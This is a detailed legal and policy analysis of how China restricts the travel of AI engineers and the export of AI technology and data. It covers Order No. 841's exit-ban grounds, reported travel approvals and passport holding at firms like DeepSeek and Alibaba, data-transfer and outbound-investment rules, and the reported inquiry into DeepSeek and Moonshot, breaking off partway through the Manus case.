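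The last item in Article 12 of the 2012 law also covers any other ground set out in a law or an administrative regulation. The State Council issues administrative regulations itself, so the government can create new exit bans without going back to the legislature, and it did so at least twice in 2026.

### Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, and the government published it on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) led with safety warnings for tourists. Much of the regulation covers such matters, including visa agencies and false documents. The provisions that matter for AI are in Articles 3, 4 and 6. The newsletter Sinocism gives the text in Chinese and English in *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

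Article 4 has three grounds for stopping Chinese citizens from leaving the country. Immigration authorities can ban a citizen for six months to three years after administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. A State Council department or a provincial government can impose a ban of the same length, counted from the person's return to China, for unlawful activities abroad that endanger national security and interests. The commerce ministry and other State Council departments can stop a citizen from leaving for breaking the rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

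The technology ground has no stated time limit. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, points this out, as do Song and Guan. Article 4 does not require the department to check whether the danger has passed, though one could argue that the ban should end when it does. An open-ended ban is hard to justify for AI, where most secrets would lose their value before even a three-year limit, like the one for the other grounds, ran out.

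Article 4 also does not specify who must establish the breach. The border-crossing ground requires a detention penalty first. The technology ground does not mention a penalty, conviction or completed investigation, so the ministry that wants to impose the ban can apparently decide for itself that the person broke the rules. The danger also need only be one that "may" arise. The breach is the more demanding of the two conditions, and its reach depends on export rules that the same ministry helps to write. If the ministry adopts the AI entries it proposed in October for the export catalogue, more conduct by AI engineers could lead to an exit ban without any change to Order No. 841.

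Sending people abroad can itself breach the law. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), in another Han Kun note, connect Article 4 with the outbound-investment regulation that took effect on 1 July. That regulation forbids transferring export-prohibited technology by posting technicians abroad, arranging for people to work there, training them across borders or giving technical guidance remotely. Song and Guan add that talking to somebody, giving remote access or carrying a portable device may also transfer controlled technology. They advise a legal check when staff join a foreign competitor or a core team relocates. It is less clear that an engineer who emigrates independently, carrying no files, has exported anything. The government would have to show that controlled technology had passed or was passing to a foreigner, not merely that the engineer knew it.

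That limit makes the new ground narrower than the 2012 one, which requires no breach. Order No. 841 therefore adds little to the government's legal powers, but it does name the commerce ministry, which runs export controls, as a body that can keep people in the country. *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), by CMS, another law firm, describes the order and the outbound-investment regulation as an express legal basis for travel limits in technology cases. Companies and their staff now know that a careless technology deal can lead to someone being barred from leaving China.

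Article 6 improves the procedure for exit bans and is worded broadly enough to cover bans on older grounds. The authority must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to seek redress. The article does not say that this notice must come before the ban takes effect, although Song and Guan read it that way. It requires the authority to inform the immigration service promptly and to inform the person, so someone could still learn of a ban at the airport.

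The exception is wide, allowing the authority to withhold notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. A ban on the technology ground is already based on a danger to technological security, so a ministry could easily treat almost any such case as a matter of national security. Border officers then tell the traveller only what the authority's instructions contain.

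A person who is notified of an exit ban can probably use the ordinary remedies of Chinese administrative law, which are to sue or to ask the department that made the decision to reconsider it. If reconsideration fails, they can go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling. None of these remedies leads to a body outside the state that would readily question a central ministry's judgment on security, and a person who does not know the reasons for a ban has little basis for challenging it.

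Article 3 contains a simpler power that could matter just as much on the day of travel. Immigration officers can refuse a travel document or stop a departure if the traveller gives false information. People applying to leave must give true and lawful reasons, and officers can question them and ask for documents and electronic data. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday while carrying an interview schedule from a foreign lab would be at risk, even if the interview itself was legal.

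### Exit restrictions under the supply-chain rules

The State Council's regulations on industrial and supply-chain security took effect on 7 April 2026, and Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026) includes an English translation. Articles 14 and 15 let the government retaliate against foreign states, companies and individuals that harm China's supply chains, for example by prohibiting people in China from dealing with them. If a person or organisation in China does not carry out these measures, Article 16 lets the authorities bar them from government contracts and data exports, and restrict them from entering or leaving China.

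This power could affect AI staff indirectly. If China barred dealings with an American AI company under these rules, a researcher in Shanghai who continued a joint project with it could face an exit restriction, even if the project involved no secret and no controlled technology. According to CMS, the commerce ministry placed seven American entities active in advanced technology on its countermeasures list on 5 August, and people in China may not cooperate with them. Article 16 would apply only if a listing was made under the supply-chain regulations, and the ministry can use other laws for the same purpose. The article does not specify how long a restriction lasts or provide a separate procedure for challenging it.

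### The official defence and its critics

When Order No. 841 took effect, the National Immigration Administration complained that foreign media had misread it. The agency told the state-run Global Times that the order puts no extra controls on ordinary citizens and does not affect tourism, family visits, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). An unnamed professor at the China People's Police University added that the authorities can use the technology ground only if they find both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to industrial or technological security.

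The professor is right about the text of Article 4. Song and Guan agree that the government cannot use it against someone merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order creates no general system of exit approval. Reports of sweeping new controls on Chinese travellers were therefore exaggerated. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) counts more than 697 million border crossings in 2025. Chinese people made many of those crossings, and very few of these travellers know anything about export-controlled technology.

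But the professor's defence covers only Article 4. The 2012 law still allows an exit ban based only on a prediction of harm, so the two conditions do not protect an engineer who has broken no rule. The argument would be stronger if the government had promised to use only the new ground in technology cases.

Critics focus on the wording. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, says that officials can define security and criminal activities vaguely and adjust the definitions easily. His criticism fits "technological security", which Article 4 does not define. The phrase "or other regulations", which follows export control and technology trade, is also open-ended. Chong also cited the June detention of an American political analyst in Yunnan as a sign of how widely China might use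 its powers, but that case is weak evidence about Article 4, which applies only to Chinese citizens.

Taiwan's government has raised the concern that Taiwanese people who work in technology and semiconductors on the mainland could face exit bans. A spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that they had no need to worry. But Beijing considers people from Taiwan to be Chinese citizens, so the wording of Article 4 is less reassuring than that reply.

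### Comparison with the United States

The *Global Times* article also argues that other countries restrict travel for security reasons. Australia can refuse or cancel a passport on reasonable suspicion that the holder would prejudice the security of Australia or another country. The US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are causing, or are likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

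Like China's 2012 law, the American rule rests on a prediction of harm and does not require a crime. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad. The government can therefore use this power against someone because of what they know. But its threshold of serious damage is higher than the one in China's law, and the procedural protections are much stronger. The State Department must give its reasons in writing, the person can ask for a hearing, and independent courts can review the result.

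The United States mostly restricts the transfer of technology rather than the travel of people who know about it. Its export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A Californian chip company may therefore need a licence before it shows certain designs to a Chinese employee. An American engineer would also need a licence to explain those designs in Shanghai, and people who break the rules can be imprisoned. The rules do not stop the engineer from travelling there, and they exempt published information. The temporary orders that the *Global Times* expert mentions bar people from taking part in exports, not from leaving the country.

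American officials with access to classified information are a closer comparison to China's secrecy-involved personnel. They have to report private trips abroad in advance and often need approval. An official who breaks these rules risks losing their clearance and therefore their job, but can resign and then travel. In China, the cooling-off period delays travel after resignation.

### Known use by December 2026

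As of early December 2026, there is no well-known case of an exit ban imposed on the technology ground of Order No. 841, and no ministry appears to have published detailed rules for applying it. Article 4 does not call for such rules, whereas Article 7 orders the immigration administration and the market regulator to write measures for registering visa agencies. The departments that impose the bans are therefore still left to decide basic questions, such as what evidence of a breach is enough and when a ban should end.

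Less than three months have passed since the order took effect, so the lack of cases is not surprising. Outsiders may learn less about the scope of the power from cases than Chong expects, because the authorities can keep a ban secret even from the person it concerns until they try to travel, and that person may have good reasons not to talk to a journalist afterwards. An observer who saw only that somebody did not get on a plane also could not tell whether officials had used this power or the 2012 ground.

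Companies can control staff travel before any case arises. Song and Guan recommend that firms include foreign travel in their export-control checks, keep written records and limit what each traveller may discuss, with extra care for researchers in AI, chips and a few other fields. Chen, Duan and Xie also advise firms to review trips by technical staff before departure. An employer that follows this advice will be running its own form of exit approval, although Order No. 841 does not require one.

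## Reported travel restrictions on AI staff and their families

Since early 2025, journalists have reported that officials or employers control the foreign travel of some engineers and executives at private AI companies. Most of these staff probably do not hold posts with access to state secrets. Almost all of the reporting relies on anonymous sources.

### Advice against visiting the United States, February 2025

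The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the Reuters summary in the Taipei Times (2025), anyone who went anyway was supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return. The Standard's version of the Reuters story, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, adds that officials also discouraged trips to American allies unless they were absolutely necessary.

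This was advice, not a ban. GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings from officials in technology centres including Beijing and Shanghai, so it is unclear whether the central government ordered them.

The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States would have an executive detained and use the case as a bargaining chip. The fear of detention had some basis. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei, at the United States' request, and she could not go home for almost three years. Some AI founders may therefore have welcomed the warning.

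As examples, the Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, and that the founder of another Chinese AI company cancelled a trip to the United States. Liang's absence is weak evidence because he rarely appears in public. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately answered Reuters' questions.

### Passports at DeepSeek, March 2025

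In March 2025 the American technology site The Information published *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, by Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told them that its executives had recently forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that the government of Zhejiang province had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

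The Indian outlets NDTV and Firstpost also cite the same article for the claim that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key staff so that they could not leave China without approval.

It is unclear who was behind the travel restrictions. Osawa and Liu attribute them to company executives, while NDTV presents them as part of a government effort to prevent leaks and defections. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, noted that nobody had confirmed whether they came from management or the state. It also put DeepSeek's staff at about 130, so the number of its employees without passports cannot have been large.

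DeepSeek had its own reasons to keep its engineers in China. Its R1 model had just made them attractive to competitors, and without passports they could not easily take jobs abroad. But the screening of investors suggests that officials were already closely involved with the company, and its executives may have acted on an official request that was hard to refuse.

### Approval for leading AI staff, May 2026

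Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had introduced a stricter system, requiring some people in advanced AI work to get approval from "relevant authorities" before any trip abroad. Those instructed included start-up founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) has the opening of the article, and ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) has a much longer text.

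Bloomberg did not say how many sources it had. It also could not establish how many people the rule affected, how senior they were or which jobs officials might add later.

Its sources said that some private-sector AI engineers had already been required to report their travel plans for some time, but had not necessarily needed permission. This supports part of the Journal's account from the year before. Engineers who now need approval must wait for an answer before leaving, and can miss a conference if none comes in time.

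The industry ministry did not answer a faxed request for comment, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded. Reuters repeated the story the same day but could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* claims that top engineers at other companies were also handing their passports to employers. Bloomberg's report, in the version ThePrint carried, mentions this practice only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web may have had other information, or it may have merged Bloomberg's report with the earlier one about DeepSeek.

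### Approval for spouses and children, September 2026

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to go abroad, even for short trips. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already told several specialists about the requirement. The wider restrictions affected well-known start-up founders and the heads of companies that officials considered strategically important, and officials planned to add more people over time.

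*怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they will all run to America?"), 黃's (2026) summary for Newtalk, includes several of Bloomberg's qualifications: the measure was not a complete ban on travel, it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone whose own travel was restricted, and there was no evidence that the Manus sale had prompted it. *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* ("China is keeping its AI talent at home", 2026), from the Russian trade site SecurityLab, adds that the industry ministry had not commented publicly and that the authorities had not published a list of the posts or companies affected, or the criteria for choosing them.

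In a summary from 1 October, 吳 writes that the official aim is to prevent leaks through relatives. 吳 adds that outside observers suspected officials would use the families' safety as a pretext for stopping whole households from fleeing.

The suspicion is plausible, because relatives matter more as a reason for the engineer to come home than as possible couriers for code. Anyone able to copy the code could send it over the internet, without needing a spouse to carry a drive through an airport. An engineer whose partner and children are in Hangzhou is likely to return from a conference in Vancouver, and officials who control the family's travel can keep them there in the meantime. This might even make officials more willing to let the engineer go. But this is an inference from how the rule would work, and none of Bloomberg's sources is known to have described such a policy.

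### How approval works in practice

China has not published any procedure for approving trips by private AI staff. Its older system for state employees gives some idea of how the new one might work.

Under rules from 2003, state bodies register officials at county level and above, along with many managers of state companies, with the police. Registered people need their employer's consent to get a passport for private travel. Registration depends mostly on rank. In AI, according to Bloomberg's sources, agencies choose individuals for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. A 27-year-old who designed a training method could therefore be chosen when the vice-president for advertising was not. This is a sensible way to protect tacit knowledge, which junior staff often hold, but engineers cannot tell from their job titles whether the restrictions apply to them.

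Bloomberg reported that government agencies told people they were on the list, but not whether they did so in writing, by telephone or at a meeting with the employer. Going through the employer would be easiest, because the company knows who does which work and sees every leave request.

Who approves the trips is less clear. For secrecy posts, the usual approving body is the one that appointed the person, but no government body appoints an engineer at a private company. Another authority must decide, and Bloomberg did not identify it. The industry ministry appears in the coverage because reporters asked it for comment, which does not show that it approves trips.

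An employer that holds its employees' passports can easily enforce travel approval, because it can release a passport only for an approved trip and border officers don't need to know about the arrangement. ThePrint notes that state-owned enterprises are known to hold the passports of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials.

Enforcement is harder if engineers keep their passports, because an employer's refusal to approve a trip is not a formal exit ban. Officials could address this by imposing a ban on everyone on the list and suspending it for each approved trip, but there is no public evidence that they do. They may not need to, because an engineer warned by a government department will probably ask for permission instead of trying to leave without it.

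Travel restrictions are even harder to enforce on relatives, because an engineer's employer normally has no authority over a spouse who works elsewhere. According to InternetUA, the departments informed the specialists but not their families. Officials may therefore be relying on engineers to make their families comply, with the engineers' own careers at risk if the families don't.

### From state institutes to private companies

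China's older travel controls on nuclear scientists, university researchers and state-company executives sometimes affected their families too, as 吳 mentions and South Korea's Herald Business reported in *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* ("Going this far to stop technology leaks?", 2026). The Communist Party has long regarded its members' relatives abroad as a risk. Under rules from 2014, officials whose spouses have emigrated cannot hold certain sensitive posts.

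Extending travel restrictions to private companies is a larger step than it may seem, because at a state institute the state is the employer as well as the regulator. Somebody who joined Alibaba in 2021 to work on search had no reason to expect such restrictions. If their work later became strategically important, they came under the restrictions without changing employers and perhaps without signing a new contract.

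### How strong the evidence is

The claim that officials require some leading AI staff at private firms to seek approval is fairly well supported. The Journal and Bloomberg each reported from their own sources, 15 months apart. Their accounts are consistent with officials first advising people and asking them to report trips, then later requiring permission. The Information separately found travel limits at one of the companies that Bloomberg later named.

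The evidence for passport custody is weaker. It comes from one newsroom and concerns one company, DeepSeek, in early 2025, so it does not show that the practice was common in the industry or that DeepSeek continues it. The family rule also depends on one newsroom's reporting, and InternetUA's summary mentions only two sources for the notices. Bloomberg's September report does not independently confirm its May report, because the same people may have been sources for both.

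The number of articles can be misleading, because most of them repeat Bloomberg and some exaggerate. Herald Business described the September measure as an extension to the immediate families of people already under restriction, but Bloomberg had said it was unclear whether all of them were included. SecurityLab wrote that several families had received notices, while InternetUA and 黃 wrote that the specialists received them. Together, these small changes make a measure that may affect a few dozen households look like an industry-wide rule.

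The number of people under restriction and the share of travel requests that officials refuse are not publicly known. The headlines of May and September could reflect a system that approves nearly every trip within two days or one that refuses most trips. No written notice has become public. The founders of Manus, whose case involved an investigation into a sale, are the only restricted people at private AI companies who are publicly known by name.

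Sources have good reason to ask for anonymity, since anyone who discusses the restrictions openly could lose permission to travel or face worse consequences. But anonymity also prevents readers from judging what each source could have known. "People familiar with the matter" could describe a founder who received an instruction or an investor who heard about it secondhand, and the founder would be a much better witness. People willing to talk to foreign reporters may also have more international careers than their colleagues, which may make them more likely to notice and resent travel controls.

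None of the coverage includes an official denial, but this does little to settle whether the reports are accurate. The immigration agency's public defence of Order No. 841 concerned ordinary citizens, and it could be accurate even if several hundred AI specialists needed permission to travel.

### Which laws could support the restrictions

Reporters have rarely been able to say which law, if any, officials cited to the people affected. The legal powers available to officials fit some of the reported practices much better than others.

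| Reported practice | Closest legal basis | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | None needed | Advice creates no legal duty |
| Reporting trips and answering questions afterwards | Counter-espionage rules of 2021 | Good if state security has listed the company; no power to refuse a trip |
| Company custody of passports | No clear basis for ordinary private staff | Depends on consent or pressure |
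| Approval for AI staff | State-secrets law, Art. 45; exit bans under the 2012 law | Art. 45 fits only secrecy posts; the 2012 law allows bans on individuals |
| Approval for spouses and children | Exit bans under the 2012 law | Poor, because officials would have to judge each relative a danger |

The counter-espionage rules most closely match what the Journal described. They let state security bodies list "key units", which can include private companies, and notify them in writing. A listed company must brief employees before they go abroad and interview them when they return. If officials had listed DeepSeek or Alibaba, the reporting duty would have had a solid legal basis, and the public might not have known about the listing.

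The legal basis for a private company to hold its employees' passports looks much weaker. China's Passport Law prohibits withholding passports unlawfully and allows courts, police and certain other authorities to seize them when a case requires it, but High-Flyer, a hedge fund, is not one of those authorities. The Labour Contract Law also forbids employers to keep employees' identity documents. High-Flyer could argue that its staff handed over their passports voluntarily, but an employee who wants to keep a job at a famous AI lab is not entirely free to refuse. The company would have a better argument if the staff held secrecy posts, since employers commonly keep the passports of people in such posts.

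Whether Article 45 covers the approvals reported in May depends on whether officials have designated these people as secrecy-involved personnel, which they have not disclosed. Sing Tao Daily (2026) used that legal term in the headline of its summary, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* ("China tightens exit controls on AI talent; families of secrecy-involved personnel need approval"). If the newspaper meant it literally, the approvals would have a clear basis for the staff, though still not for their relatives. But the other summaries refer to founders, executives and specialists, so the headline writer probably used the term loosely.

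The new rules of 2026 explain less of the reported travel restrictions than some coverage implies. 吳 describes Order No. 841 as the legal source for the later tightening. It took effect on 15 September, almost four months after Bloomberg reported the first approvals, and its technology ground requires a breach of export rules, which a teenager on a family holiday to the Maldives has not committed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites the outbound-investment rules as a further control. Beijing published those on 1 June, also after Bloomberg's first report. They restrict sending technical staff abroad to transfer technology, not private travel.

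The remaining ground is the national-security provision in the 2012 exit law. Officials could use it against an engineer who ignored an instruction to seek approval, though they may use it mainly as a threat. It is an awkward basis for routine approval because it lets officials bar someone from leaving but doesn't provide for a permit system.

Informal pressure therefore probably explains much of the family rule and the holding of passports, and perhaps the travel approvals at companies without state secrets. AI founders need officials' cooperation to register a chatbot for public use, get electricity for a data centre and win government customers, among other things, so few would risk losing it over a holiday.

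An informal instruction can also leave people with even less protection than a formal exit ban does. If a manager passes on a request from an unnamed department, the engineer who receives it may have no written decision to challenge and may not know which department to ask.

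## Controls on technology exports, data and company sales

China has separate rules for licensing code to a foreign partner, copying data to a server abroad and selling a company to an American buyer, none of which travel restrictions prevent. The commerce ministry licenses technology exports, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) reviews data transfers, and an office in the state planning agency can block foreign takeovers. For large language models, the export and data rules so far cover less than many news reports suggest.

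### Licences for technology exports

The oldest of these rules are the State Council's regulations on the import and export of technology, in force since 2002. They define a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling or licensing a patent, passing on an unpatented technical secret and providing a technical service, even if nothing physical crosses the border.

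Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. They can export any other technology without a licence, but they have to register the contract.

A company that wants to export restricted technology must apply twice. It first asks the commerce authorities for permission to negotiate. They consult the science authorities and have 30 working days to answer. The company can hold substantive talks and sign a contract only after they give permission. It then submits the contract, and the authorities have 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence. Requiring permission before talks makes sense for know-how, because a start-up can reveal much of its method while persuading a buyer that it works.

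### AI in the export catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. In August 2020 they revised it for the first time in 12 years and expanded the entry on information processing. The additions included voice interfaces, automated marking of exam papers, and technology that uses data analysis to push personalised information to users.

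The last of these describes the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok users. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the new entry meant that ByteDance could not hand over the algorithm without Beijing's approval. When the two governments agreed the outline of a deal in September 2025, a deputy head of China's internet regulator said that it included a licence to use the algorithm and that Beijing would review the technology export involved.

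The ministries revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and added the battery technologies in July 2025, but neither revision added large language models as such. Reports often miss this. For example, TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) describes core AI algorithms in general as restricted exports. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, reads the entry (item 96) much more narrowly, as covering speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces only when they are designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities.

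The narrower reading of the text is right, and the commerce ministry's actions support it. The ministry would have had little reason to propose 23 new AI entries in October if the existing entry already covered core algorithms. Until it adopts the new entries, the existing ones would probably not cover a method for training a coding model that a Hangzhou lab wanted to license to a company in Toronto.

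### Dual-use controls

Stricter rules apply to dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services that have civilian uses but could also strengthen a military. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers these items. A company that exports a controlled item without a licence faces a fine of five to ten times the value of the illegal business, if that value is at least 500,000 yuan.

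The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), in force since December 2024, explains how the licensing works. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is dual-use, and can ask the commerce ministry if they are unsure. They apply with a technical description and documents about who will use the technology and for what. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, not counting time spent consulting experts, but there is no deadline for the most important cases, which it sends to the State Council and sometimes also to the Central Military Commission.

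The published dual-use list appears to have no general entry for large language models. But the ministry can act faster under the dual-use rules than it can with the catalogue. With the State Council's approval, it can impose a temporary control on an unlisted technology for up to two years and extend it twice, for a maximum of six years. Most AI know-how becomes outdated sooner than that, so a temporary control could work as a permanent one. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the export could endanger national security, or if the ministry tells it so. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks would be an obvious candidate for this requirement.

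### When an engineer's work counts as an export

Both sets of rules cover spoken advice and remote access. The technology regulations apply when technology moves from inside China to outside, while the dual-use regulation also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner. CSET, which translated the regulation, notes that "outside" includes Hong Kong, so a mainland lab cannot avoid it by using an office there.

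The table shows how the two sets of rules would probably apply to some common situations, assuming the technology is on the relevant list.

| Situation | Technology regulations | Dual-use regulation |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Hangzhou coaches a foreign company by video call | Export | Export |
| Foreign colleagues log in to a code repository in China | Export | Export |
| A company sends engineers to Singapore to rebuild a system there | Export | Export |
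| A foreign engineer learns the method while working in Hangzhou | Probably no export until the method leaves China | Export |
| A Chinese engineer moves abroad and tells nobody anything | Probably no export | Probably no export |
| A Chinese engineer living in Singapore explains the method to an American employer | Unclear, because the method may already have left China | Export |

On paper, the dual-use rules can apply to Chinese citizens abroad for as long as they remain citizens. But China would struggle to enforce them against an engineer in Singapore unless the engineer came back or had family or property in China. The rules also do little to restrict language-model engineers who emigrate, because the dual-use list currently omits most of what they know.

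In June 2026 the commerce ministry invited the public to report illegal transfers of technology for strategic minerals. The possible channels it listed include joint research, consultancy and employment arrangements, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. The ministry has not published a similar list for AI, but it could easily reuse the wording.

### Rules for sending data abroad

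Training data comes under separate rules. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, creates a category of "important data", which ministries and local governments are supposed to catalogue. The State Council's regulation on network data, in force since January 2025, defines important data as data whose leak, alteration or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. "Core data" is a smaller category that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The law requires stricter management of core data but leaves the details to other rules.

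A company that wants to send important data abroad has to pass a security assessment by the internet regulator. The company explains what it is sending, why, and how the recipient will protect it. The regulator normally has 45 working days to decide after it accepts the application. In serious cases, a company that illegally sends important data abroad can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

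Large transfers of personal information also require an assessment. Under the original rules of September 2022, a company that handled data on more than a million people needed an assessment to send any personal information abroad. The regulator relaxed the rules in March 2024, and most companies now need an assessment for personal information only if they send abroad, within a year, ordinary details of more than a million people or sensitive details of at least 10,000. For smaller transfers, they can generally use a standard contract or obtain a certificate, and they need neither if they send only ordinary details of fewer than 100,000 people. Personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back is exempt if the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

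Companies had been unsure what counts as important data. Under the 2024 rules, they need not treat data as important for these assessments unless an authority has notified them that it is or has publicly classified it that way. The 2025 regulation confirmed this. It also requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security of their training data, but does not make all such data subject to export review.

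### Which training data the rules reach

The rules mainly cover data that would be dangerous or intrusive in foreign hands, which is often different from data that would help a competitor. Chat logs are the clearest case because they contain personal details and a popular chatbot has far more than a million users. Hospital records and precise maps are also likely to need review, depending on the amount of data and what the relevant ministry has listed.

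Most text from public websites would cross the border without an assessment, unless the collection contained a lot of personal information. So would much of the expensive data that specialists write for AI companies. A set of 50,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions could be worth more to a rival lab than a billion chat messages, but it contains no personal details and poses no obvious danger to the public. Under the data rules, its owner could probably send it abroad without an assessment.

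Model weights are harder to classify because a model can memorise pieces of its training data. Its weights may contain, for example, a person's address that a determined user could extract. It is unclear whether Chinese data rules treat such weights as personal information. The commerce ministry's reported July consultation on limiting exports of key training data suggests that officials are aware of significant gaps in the data rules.

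### The reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 The Information reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's best-known AI companies, had sent user data abroad. Its article, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, cites people with knowledge of the matter. The inquiry followed a report of 10 September in which Anthropic alleged that the two companies had routed sensitive user data to its Claude models.

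According to Anthropic, the two Chinese companies had Claude answer some of the questions people typed into their chatbots, without telling the users. *סערה בסין* ("Storm in China"), from the Israeli news site ynet (2026), reports that Anthropic counted more than 35 million exchanges between the companies and Claude. Only some of these involved real users' questions, but those included information about military facilities. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of training its own software on Claude's answers.

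*媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* ("Media: China investigates data security at DeepSeek and Moonshot"), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), relays more detail from the Western report. The regulator sent staff to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. Officials reportedly feared that Americans could access military, police and corporate data.

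The evidence for the inquiry is moderate. All these accounts trace back to The Information, which cited unnamed sources, and the underlying allegation comes from a competitor of both companies. But the allegation is specific, and a data regulator would have an obvious reason to check it.

If Anthropic is right, the companies may well have broken the data-export rules. Forwarding a Chinese user's question to a server abroad is a transfer of data, and enough of these transfers would require an assessment. The exemption for data that nobody has classified as important would not cover personal information. A question about a military base could also contain a state secret, whatever the user intended.

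The regulator seems more interested in what the companies sent out of China than in what they learned in return. Stan (2026) points out in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba is not the focus, although Anthropic accused it of a larger campaign to extract Claude's abilities. That fits the purpose of the data rules, because distillation brings know-how into China, which no Chinese export rule forbids.

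### New rules on outbound investment

The State Council's outbound-investment provisions, in force since 1 July 2026, apply when someone in mainland China puts money, shares or other assets into a business abroad. Companies had long needed to register or get approval for such investments. The provisions add technology, data and national security to the same procedure. They also cover individual residents, although detailed rules for individuals are still to come.

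Article 13 bars investors from transferring prohibited technology abroad, or restricted technology without permission, including through staff postings and remote guidance. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, say companies commonly used such arrangements to disguise exports of controlled technology. They advise AI companies to check whether overseas teams can access model parameters or development systems in China, and whether running a model on foreign servers counts as an export.

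Article 13 adds no technologies to the control lists, so for now it does not stop an AI company whose methods are not in the catalogue from sending engineers to its Singapore office. It also applies only when there is an investment. An engineer who takes a salaried job in London has not made one, but a founder who sets up a new parent company in Singapore probably has.

Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investment. Zhong Lun expects it to cover sensitive industries, technologies and data, but the government has not yet specified which investments companies must file. This review could matter more than Article 13 because it does not depend on whether a method is listed in a catalogue.

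Companies that break the provisions can be fined up to 10 percent of the amount they invested. For a start-up that puts $200,000 into a foreign shell company, the fine is at most $20,000. The authorities can also order an investor to sell its foreign shares or assets, and can bar it from investing abroad for one to three years. Both of these penalties are much more serious than the fine.

### Supply-chain security

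The supply-chain regulations of April 2026 are broader and vaguer. Ministries draw up a list of critical sectors, watch for risks to them and can take emergency measures in a crisis. Article 12 requires companies and research institutions to improve their risk controls so that core technologies and related systems and data remain "safe and controllable". The article does not define this phrase or require any licences, so by itself it gives an AI lab little guidance.

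The retaliation provisions, which can also lead to exit restrictions, have more force. They let Beijing restrict the technology exported to those responsible for harming China's supply chains, so it could keep know-how from a particular foreign company even when the export catalogue would allow the transfer. An American cloud company that abruptly stopped serving a Chinese lab could face an investigation under them.

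### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Beijing took action over Manus after the company behind it had left China.

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, had run a software company in Wuhan since about 2015. According to Chambers, engineers at a later company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and became famous within days. Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that spring, which prompted an inquiry by the US Treasury.

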